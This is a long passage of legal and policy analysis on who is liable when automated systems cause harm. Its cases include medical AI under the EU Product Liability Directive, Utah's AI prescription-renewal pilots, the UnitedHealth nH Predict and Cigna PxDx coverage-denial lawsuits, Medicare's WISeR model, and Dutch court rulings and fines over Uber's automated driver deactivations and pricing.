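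The developer may also rely on regulatory clearance as a defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full premarket approval by the FDA blocks most claims under state law that a device was unsafe. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this route generally leaves patients free to sue, though clearance may still impress a jury. A developer that avoids regulation by keeping its software outside the FDA's definition of a device gives up this possible defence.

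### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European patients will soon find it easier to claim compensation from the developer. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products marketed from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud. Software marketed earlier stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through an update, can bring it under the new ones.

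The patient still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If its very purpose is to prevent harm, a court must consider any failure to do so. Software meant to catch brain bleeds fits that description, but missing a bleed does not always make it defective.

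If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets without letting the developer withhold everything. It must presume that the software was defective if:

1. the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
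2. the patient shows that the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
3. he shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typically consistent with the defect. In technically complex cases, if the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link even after disclosure, he only has to show that it is likely for the court to presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

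The "likely" test helps the patient more in some countries than in others. German courts normally require a judge to be convinced of a fact, so the new test is noticeably easier to meet. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the patient may gain little there. In either country he needs some initial evidence, perhaps disclosed test results showing that the software often missed bleeds like his.

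The directive also prevents the developer from using a contract to exclude its liability to the patient. The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, though the developer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. The developer can also be liable for a defect introduced by an update after the sale, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Regulatory approval is not a defence in itself. The developer can generally still avoid liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence.

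A hospital that only uses the software is not liable under the directive, although one that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer. National law still governs claims that a hospital chose the software badly or ignored its instructions. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such fault-based claims easier. Courts could have ordered users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, and could have presumed a link between a user's fault and the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

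The withdrawn rules would have mattered less to this patient than to someone harmed by software acting without a clinician. According to the proposal's preamble, they did not need to cover cases in which AI only gave information or advice and a person then made the harmful decision, because one could trace the harm to that person.

### Utah's prescriptions without a doctor's decision

In Utah, a company called Doctronic has been testing software meant to renew prescriptions without a doctor's decision in each case. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks a database of past prescriptions, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start treatments, change doses or renew controlled substances.

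The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, called for a doctor to check the first 250 patients' prescription renewals before they reached a pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Doctors would then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later required 250 checked prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group could move to the next stage.

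Suppose that in a later phase the software renews a woman's blood pressure drug without access to her recent blood test, which showed failing kidneys. No radiologist or hospital is involved. Doctronic built the software and runs it, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes it as "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure". Removing the clinician makes it easier to say who is responsible, because the company has nobody obvious to blame.

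Doctronic could still argue that it met the standard of care. The memorandum says that busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little review of recent tests, and that Utah pharmacists can provide emergency refills from dispensing records alone. But it also says that a fuller record matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles. The memorandum recommends that the company encourage patients to share their records or see a doctor by video, without requiring either. If the woman had declined both, Doctronic might argue in court that this was her choice.

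The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact and requires Doctronic to cover claims against the state agencies involved. A patient could try to sue a doctor who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient, but the licensing division has promised not to discipline that doctor for the renewal. This promise is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the named doctor as "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and says that licensing standards are untouched.

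The agreement also requires Doctronic to log every decision the system makes, which could give a court more evidence than a doctor's hurried click. But it exempts the software from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

Doctronic's public statements also conflicted with its terms of service. IT Brief UK quotes its co-founder Adam Oskowitz as saying of possible harm to patients that "we will take the risk". But the state office found that the terms stated Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the office proposed deleting the statement and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, lists updated terms "to clarify liability" among the changes to the pilot, and the office now says that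 companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy covering the AI, which according to Fortune (2026) holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. The original agreement did not list insurance among the company's obligations. The office now says companies in its pilots must carry insurance that covers AI or insure themselves before enrolling anyone. A company that insures itself pays awards out of its own funds, so whether a badly injured patient receives the full amount depends on a young company's finances.

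In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because doctors were still approving every renewal. After criticism of particular drugs, the state removed two from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the cases where doctors disagreed with the software carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk.

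Those results are weak evidence of what the software would do unsupervised, since doctors could stop its mistakes. A clean record over 250 unsupervised renewals would also be weak evidence, because a system that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would have about a one-in-twelve chance of completing that many without seriously harming anyone. An insurer therefore has very little evidence to use in pricing the risk.

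Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026, and the office said any extension would need a new decision. In the autumn, before that term ended, the state went further and let Nolla Health test software that issues first prescriptions, for acne creams and similar treatments. Two doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For up to 500 more, the software prescribes directly and a doctor checks every case afterwards. Moving to each new stage requires 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

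Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asks in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA permission, and whether federal law lets software prescribe at all. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene in the renewal programme. An injured patient could still raise the same questions in court. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

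## Who answers when an insurer refuses to pay for care

The woman whose insurer's software predicted a sixteen-day stay in a nursing home probably has no injury claim against the people treating her, who want her to stay until she can go home safely. The insurer wants to stop paying. A month in a nursing home can cost more than $12,000, so for many patients a refusal to pay ends the care, but the insurer can say that it has refused her only money.

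Suppose she has a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private company provides Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. The government pays the company a largely fixed amount for each member, so the company keeps more money if she leaves care sooner.

### How an average becomes a last day

Software might predict that ten patients will each need 16 days of care, when they actually need 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 24 and 27. The prediction is exactly right on average, but if the insurer stops paying on day 16, four patients lose a total of 25 days of care that they need. The five who recover early don't make up for this, because they would have gone home early anyway.

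A prediction can become a limit without any announcement if managers give staff a target. An employee who has to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length has about four hours' leeway on a 16-day stay. The effect depends on whether the target applies to each patient or to her whole caseload. The ten patients above need 160 days in total, as the software predicted, so she could meet a caseload target and still let the slower patients stay as long as they need, but meeting a target for each patient would require ending four stays too soon.

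The patient then receives a notice that payment will stop, normally at least two days ahead. She can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews such decisions for Medicare. If she keeps receiving care during the appeal and loses, she owes the bill. Patients rarely appeal refusals of any kind. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that in 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance, and patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those refusals.

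### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. After a month without physical activity, he began physical therapy in a nursing home, and UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for his stay from 1 to 20 July. It then told him more days were "not medically necessary". According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), his therapist's notes still listed "Paralysis/Weakness". His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023.

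His estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool developed by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 for $2.5 billion. They say the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to estimate the length of stay and a discharge date. They allege that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the prediction, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. They also allege that staff refused to show patients the tool's reports, calling them proprietary.

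Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, had surgery after a fall in August 2023, and her doctor referred her for about three months of nursing care. After two weeks, UnitedHealthcare gave notice that it would stop paying. She won her appeal on 27 September, but a second refusal had arrived the day before. The reviewers rejected her appeal against a later notice, although she allegedly still couldn't walk, and she paid about $10,000 herself. The complaint says that she asked after each refusal which doctor had decided, and that the company would not tell her. After her next operation she went home without nursing care because she expected more refusals.

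UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the 1% target, the discipline and the claim that nobody reviewed Lokken's records. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), where each side summarises its case, the company says that "physician medical directors, not AI" made the decisions. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, calls nH Predict a care-support tool that it shares with providers and caregivers to help plan a patient's recovery.

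The two accounts conflict about whether patients and their doctors could see the predictions. Their conflict about who decided is smaller than it seems, because a doctor may have approved every refusal and still have had little freedom to depart from the predicted date.

### What the 90% error rate measures

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, meaning that 90% of the refusals patients appeal are reversed. Many news reports and social media posts have repeated the figure. The plaintiffs offer it "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but do not yet have direct proof. UnitedHealth denies it and says the figure seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

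Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how many refusals are wrong. Let *a* be the share of refusals that patients appeal, *r* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of the remaining refusals that are wrong. If appeals always reach the right answer, the error rate for all refusals is

*e* = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

Appeal records show what share of refusals patients appeal and what share of those appeals they win, but not what share of the unappealed refusals were wrong. If patients appeal 120 of 1,000 refusals and win 100 of those appeals, which is close to the national figures for 2023, the reversal rate is 83% regardless of whether the other 880 refusals were correct. The error rate across all 1,000 is 10% if those 880 were all correct, about 36% if 30% of them were wrong, and 98% if all of them were wrong.

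The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Combined with a 90% reversal rate, that would allow an error rate anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. But the 0.2% comes from a study of insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which serve mostly younger people. The 12% figure is a better guide to Medicare Advantage, although it covers requests for all kinds of care, not only nursing-home stays that an insurer cuts short.

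It isn't obvious whether *u* is higher or lower than *r*. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which suggests that *u* is lower. But a confused patient who lives alone may badly need care and be unable to appeal. Not every reversal corrects an unreasonable decision, since a doctor may have sent better records for the appeal. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth gives in when a case reaches a judge, which would raise the reversal rate at that stage regardless of the merits.

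The plaintiffs' experience also fits poorly with the 90% figure. The first five patients described in the complaint won two of their initial appeals and lost at least seven. They are not a random sample, though, because patients who win and get their care have less reason to sue.

The national figures still imply more than 300,000 successful appeals in a year. An insurer that loses four appeals out of five has good reason to ask independent doctors to check a random sample of the refusals nobody appealed, which would give an estimate of *u*. To measure the tool's own errors, the doctors would also have to compare its predictions with the number of days patients turned out to need.

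### A lawsuit about a promise

Medicare patients normally have to complete a long series of appeals before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued on 13 February. Taking the allegations as true, he reasoned that no patient could finish the appeals if UnitedHealth refused payment again whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got near the last stage. He also reasoned that patients who went without care in the meantime could suffer harm that a later payment would not undo.

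Tunheim nevertheless dismissed five of the seven claims. Federal standards for Medicare Advantage override state law on the same subject, and they already cover how insurers decide what to pay for. A court could not decide whether UnitedHealth had used "reasonable standards" under state insurance law without ruling on that subject. The federal regulation requiring insurers to consider each patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes therefore helped defeat claims that UnitedHealth had failed to assess people individually.

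The two surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's statement to members, in its own documents, that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. If software made the decisions, the company may have broken its contract. Tunheim could let these claims proceed because a court only has to compare what UnitedHealth promised with what it did. This lets the plaintiffs pursue the company, but for a narrower wrong than the one they allege. UnitedHealth could win by proving that doctors made the decisions, even if they made them badly. An insurer that made no such promise might not face even this claim.

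UnitedHealth still argues that federal law bars the whole case. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a different lawsuit, over how UnitedHealthcare marketed its Medicare Advantage plans, ruling that federal law overrides state law (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*). That court covers California and other western states, so its ruling does not bind Tunheim.

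### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March granted the plaintiffs much of the evidence they wanted. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also produce records of how it trained, evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care. Some of these records go back to 2017, two years before the company began using the tool, so the plaintiffs can compare how it treated its staff before and after.

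The order also covers documents on the projected savings from buying naviHealth and on the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI review board. It mentions a 2024 Senate investigation that found the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is a good reason to look at the documents, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase doesn't show what effect the software had.

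UnitedHealth does not have to reveal the source code, the underlying data or the medical guidelines behind the tool. That may not matter much for this lawsuit, since an instruction to follow the prediction would be strong evidence however the software worked. It would matter more to a patient trying to prove that the predictions were too short for people like her. The company also produced evidence that it doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. If so, the tool cannot have caused the refusals of rehabilitation-hospital care that some plaintiffs describe.

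In August 2026 the two sides argued over what the plaintiffs could recover. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) says that members paid too much for their insurance because they were promised a proper review and did not get one. This theory suits a class action because everyone who overpaid has the same kind of loss, and nobody has to prove she needed more days in a nursing home. But it might return only part of Kell's $130 monthly premium, although her care cost her about $10,000. As an alternative, the plaintiffs ask for compensation for the broken promises themselves.

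UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally may not second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had raised this defence more than a year too late. On 1 September a magistrate judge allowed the defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026).

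By then the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, or whether nH Predict made any of the decisions. The plaintiffs had hoped to be ready for trial in September 2027, but several deadlines have since slipped. Three of the patients who were alive when they joined the lawsuit have died.

### Cigna's one-second signatures

UnitedHealth's defence depends on doctors having made the decisions, but a case against another insurer, Cigna, shows why a doctor's signature may not prove that they did. Cigna's PxDx software compares the code for a test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is not on Cigna's list of accepted pairs, the software marks the claim for refusal. Potter reports that patients allege doctors then signed these refusals in batches, at about one a second, without opening the files. Cigna denies wrongdoing, according to Healthcare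 Dive.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if each claim had been given five minutes.

Cigna has said that PxDx handles routine, inexpensive tests after the patient has had them, so nobody goes without care. This makes the harm smaller than in Lokken's case, though the patient may still get a bill. Quickly approving a refusal may also be reasonable if a test is never useful for a given diagnosis. But the code on the claim may be wrong or leave out a second illness that justified the test, and even a well-qualified doctor can't notice this without opening the file.

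PxDx applies fixed rules and nH Predict makes a statistical forecast, but the allegations about both raise the same problem. Even when every refusal carries the name of a doctor qualified to make it, the patient may be unable to find anyone who considered her case. The question of what a reviewer needs to exercise real judgment applies to human oversight generally.

### Rules that require individual judgment

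Since January 2024, Medicare's rules have explicitly required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. A doctor or another health professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In guidance that February, the agency that runs Medicare said insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end payment on the prediction alone. In the example of the ten patients, the insurer would have to check how each one was doing on day 16.

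These rules came too late for Lokken and Kell's refusals in 2023. Patients they cover can use them in an appeal, but it is mainly up to the agency to inspect insurers and penalise those that break the rules. A patient who wants compensation faces the same obstacle as the plaintiffs in Minnesota.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar principles to health insurance that the state regulates. Software used to judge medical necessity must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. Only a doctor or another competent licensed professional may refuse, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. Signing a refusal in one second without opening the file would break this rule. The law leaves insurers freer to automate approvals,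 which is reasonable because approvals rarely harm patients.

The word "solely" leaves some room for argument, as it does in Europe's data protection law. An insurer could say that it considered a patient's latest therapy notes as well as the forecast, even if the notes never changed the result. Tunheim's reasoning also suggests that Medicare Advantage members could not rely on the law, because federal standards already govern their coverage decisions. Federal law also largely keeps states from regulating the plans of the many employers that pay for their workers' care directly instead of buying insurance.

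### Medicare's own experiment

As regulators restricted how private insurers use software to refuse care, Medicare began using more software in its own decisions. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required approval in advance. Potter writes that it reviewed fewer than 400,000 such requests in 2023, about one for every hundred people it covered, while Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million decisions, almost two per member.

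In January 2026 Medicare started the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations. If a provider doesn't request approval in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays. The companies may use software to approve requests, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse one.

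Medicare has a serious reason to check some of these claims. Its spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, far faster than the number of wounds could plausibly have grown. Unnecessary procedures can also injure patients. The model excludes emergency care and treatment that would be dangerous to delay.

The main worry is that Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. With a hypothetical share of 10%, a company would earn $2,000 for preventing a $20,000 implant and nothing for approving it. A clinician has to sign the refusal, but she works for a company that gains from it, much as UnitedHealth's medical directors do.

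To judge whether the reviews were working well, Medicare would have to find out what happened to the patients who went without treatment. Lower spending in the six states would not be enough by itself, because a company saves Medicare the same $20,000 whether it stops a useless implant or one that would have relieved a patient's pain. The share of refusals that providers get overturned would not be enough either, since some providers will not challenge them.

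## Who answers to a driver

When Uber closes a driver's account, he knows which company did it. Uber built and runs the software and sends him the message, so it can't refer him to a separate developer, as an employer could refer April to its supplier. He may still get no answer, because Uber can say he runs his own business and only uses its app, in which case he can't claim unfair dismissal. It can also say it has to keep its rules secret because fraudsters would exploit them.

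Drivers have challenged both positions, mostly in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Many of those who sued there live in Britain.

### Why it matters whether Uber is an employer

Employees who lose their jobs can usually ask a court or tribunal to decide whether the employer had a good reason and followed a fair procedure. Self-employed drivers can generally rely only on their contract, which the platform wrote. Drivers' employment status therefore affects who can question the platform about a deactivation, as well as whether they get the minimum wage and sick pay.

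In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category between employees and the self-employed, with rights to the minimum wage and paid holiday. But British law generally lets only employees claim unfair dismissal, so a driver usually can't ask an employment tribunal to decide whether Uber was fair to take away his work.

That September, the Amsterdam District Court (2021) went further, ruling in a case brought by the trade union FNV that Uber's drivers had employment contracts and came under the taxi industry's collective agreement. It described Uber's control over them as "modern employer authority". Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, lists Uber's algorithmic management and the disciplining effect of its ratings among the court's reasons.

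On 27 January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to treat all the Uber drivers as employees. Eurofound (2026) notes that some drivers had supported Uber, saying they were independent entrepreneurs, and that the judges applied criteria from an earlier Dutch Supreme Court case about the delivery company Deliveroo. Those criteria include how far a person behaves like an entrepreneur. Employment status can differ between drivers, as the headline of Dutch News' *Uber drivers may or may not be employees, appeal court rules* (2026) suggests. For example, one driver may work for three platforms and have private customers, while another waits for Uber's offers fifty hours a week.

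Deciding each driver's case separately is fair because drivers differ, but each must then argue their own case at their own expense, while Uber holds much of the evidence about how closely its software directs them. If courts examined Workday's role job by job, as the company argues they should, rejected applicants would be in much the same position.

Data protection law gives employees and self-employed people the same rights over their data. Drivers have used it to challenge deactivations and to get evidence that they are employees.

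### The judgments of 2021

The App Drivers & Couriers Union began challenging the dismissal of drivers in the UK and Portugal in October 2020, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The drivers won their first victory in February 2021, when the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers because software alone had dismissed them. The victory was weak because Uber had not taken part in the case. Uber told reporters that it had only just heard of the case and that the judgment was "automatic and not considered", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

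In March the same court decided three cases in which the companies did defend themselves, two against Uber and one against Ola, a ride platform founded in India. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains the results. The drivers wanted to know the logic behind the companies' decisions about them. They relied on the part of the GDPR that grants this information for decisions covered by Article 22, so they had to show that a decision was solely automated and affected them significantly.

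The drivers lost on Uber's matching of drivers to passengers because the judges thought they had not properly explained why it affected them significantly. They also lost on Ola's trip assignment, earnings profiles and system for detecting irregularities. These had some effect on drivers' behaviour, but the drivers had not proved it was significant.

The drivers succeeded in their challenge to Ola's automatic deductions. When Ola's software marked a trip as invalid, it took money from the driver, and the court considered this significant because it affected his rights under his contract. Ola had to tell drivers the main criteria for these decisions and the part each played, so that they could check whether a decision was correct. Gellert and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which a European court had recognised such a right to an explanation.

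A year of slightly worse trips may cost a driver more than a few deductions, but the loss does not appear on any statement. To prove it, he would need to know which trips went to other drivers and why, which was much of what he was asking the court to make Uber disclose.

The deactivation case depended on whether the decisions had been made "solely" by software. Uber said that its software only signalled possible fraud, and that an "Operational Risk team" then decided whether to end the driver's access. The drivers did not dispute this. Dutch civil courts treat an undisputed statement as proven, so the court found that people had made the decisions and refused to order an explanation of the algorithm.

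### The appeal rulings of April 2023

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour in all three cases (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

This time the judges examined what the risk team did. Uber said that one or more people in its Kraków office investigated every fraud signal by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the judges found that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. Uber had given no examples or figures for cases in which the team talked to a blocked driver and based its decision on the conversation. It also had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had, TaxiPoint reports.

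The court therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated, although people had taken part in them. Uber had the evidence, so it made sense to expect Uber to produce it. If the team often cleared drivers the software had flagged, Uber could have said how often.

The other two rulings covered software that affects drivers who keep their accounts. Six drivers had asked Uber about its batched matching, upfront prices and how it calculates average ratings. Ola's drivers had asked about their earnings profiles, the assignment of trips, and a "fraud probability score", which estimates how likely a driver is to be cheating. Uber had to provide enough information for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it, according to WageIndicator, and Ola lost on the same point. Both companies also had to provide drivers' data in a machine-readable format, and a PDF did not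 qualify.

The appeal court ordered Uber to explain its matching and pricing, implicitly treating them as decisions with a significant effect, which the lower court had declined to do. The ruling makes it much harder for a platform to argue that a trip offer is too small to matter.

Uber and Ola also argued that their fraud rules were trade secrets, and that dishonest drivers who knew the rules could evade them. SCHUFA had likewise called its factors and weights trade secrets when OQ asked about her credit score. The Amsterdam judges found it disproportionate to withhold the information, given how unexplained dismissals and penalties affect drivers. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, treats this as a rejection of the companies' position. The ruling does not require the companies to publish their source code, and a company can often explain to a driver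 why it suspected him without revealing enough to help others avoid detection.

### Making Uber comply

Six months later the drivers were back in court because two of them, one from the UK and one from Portugal, still did not have a proper explanation. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. The €584,000 corresponds to 146 days of delay at that rate, and it was to go to the drivers, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply with* that the judge wondered whether Uber was deliberately withholding information for business reasons.

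The court did accept what Uber had told another driver. Uber had explained that a rule compared his completed trips with the cancelled trips for which he received a fee, and flagged him for collecting an unusual number of cancellation fees in a short time. An honest driver can dispute such a flag, since his passengers may really have failed to turn up, and the explanation gives little new information to a driver who is cheating.

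A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or poor passenger reviews, and permanently deactivated some whose reviews stayed poor. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. Its deputy chair said Uber had deactivated drivers without warning, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

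Uber has ended the practices and appealed the fine. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters), an Uber spokesperson calls the fine disproportionate and says the company's policies include human reviews. Reuters reports that the fine is the second-largest yet under the GDPR.

A fine of this size gives every platform a reason to check its procedures. But the money goes to the state, so the French drivers would have to sue separately for lost income. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator received their complaint in 2020. They therefore waited about six years for a decision that a court may still overturn.

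### How Uber divides the fare

A driver who keeps his account still depends on software for his trips and his pay. Uber used to pay British drivers by distance and time, and kept a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers no longer saw the fare, and Uber banned them from asking passengers what they had paid.

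Researchers at Oxford found a way to check the results without Uber's cooperation. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), 258 British drivers used their data protection rights to obtain their own records from Uber, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for platform workers. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The trip numbering was inconsistent, so the researchers matched payments to trips by their times. Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure.

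Drivers and Uber disagree about what counts as work. Uber counts the time drivers spend travelling to a passenger and on the trip. An employment tribunal also counted the time they spend waiting for an offer, and the UK Supreme Court upheld its view. Between 2020 and 2024, the drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before paying for fuel, insurance and repairs.

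Adjusted for inflation, average hourly pay by the tribunal's definition fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. By Uber's definition it fell only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the decline seems to come from longer waits. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers. The new pricing could have lengthened waits, but so could recruiting more drivers, which costs Uber little because it doesn't pay them to wait.

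Before Binns and colleagues published their study, the BBC reported that Uber sometimes took as much as 47% of a fare. Uber replied that its share was not that high over a whole week and had "remained stable for many years". Binns and colleagues partly confirm Uber's claim. Uber's mean share was still 25% after it introduced dynamic pricing, although the median rose to 29%. Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on other trips.

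Uber's average share per trip can stay the same while drivers receive less of the total fares. Suppose a driver completes two trips, with invented fares of £10 and £30. Under the old rule, Uber keeps a quarter of each fare, or £10 in total. Under the new one, it keeps 10% of the small fare and 40% of the large one. Its average share per trip is still 25%, but it now receives £13 of the £40. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the records. Uber's share tended to be larger when the passenger paid more, and the driver tended to earn less per minute.

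They estimate that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 after March 2023. Inflation and the pandemic may explain some of this rise. They also had no usable data on fares for the year before dynamic pricing, because Uber had changed what it recorded. Uber now shows drivers its average share each week, but it deducts passengers' discounts and fees such as road charges from that share, so its figures are not directly comparable with these estimates.

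The averages also hide differences between drivers. Of the 114 who worked throughout the year before the change and the year after it, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

Drivers complained that they could no longer predict what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. They scored it with R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023, far worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, so pay followed new patterns that someone with many drivers' records could learn, though a driver with only his own trips would need much longer.

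The 258 drivers, out of about 100,000 in the UK, were volunteers, and people with grievances may have been keener to join. Binns and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. The changes in Uber's share of the fare are the most reliable finding, since they follow directly from how the company now sets prices.

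A foundation called WIE International has brought a collective action in a Dutch court, seeking compensation for people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since December 2020. It argues in its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* that Uber violates Article 22 by automatically setting pay and assigning trips. It also wants Uber to delete the personal data it used to train its models.

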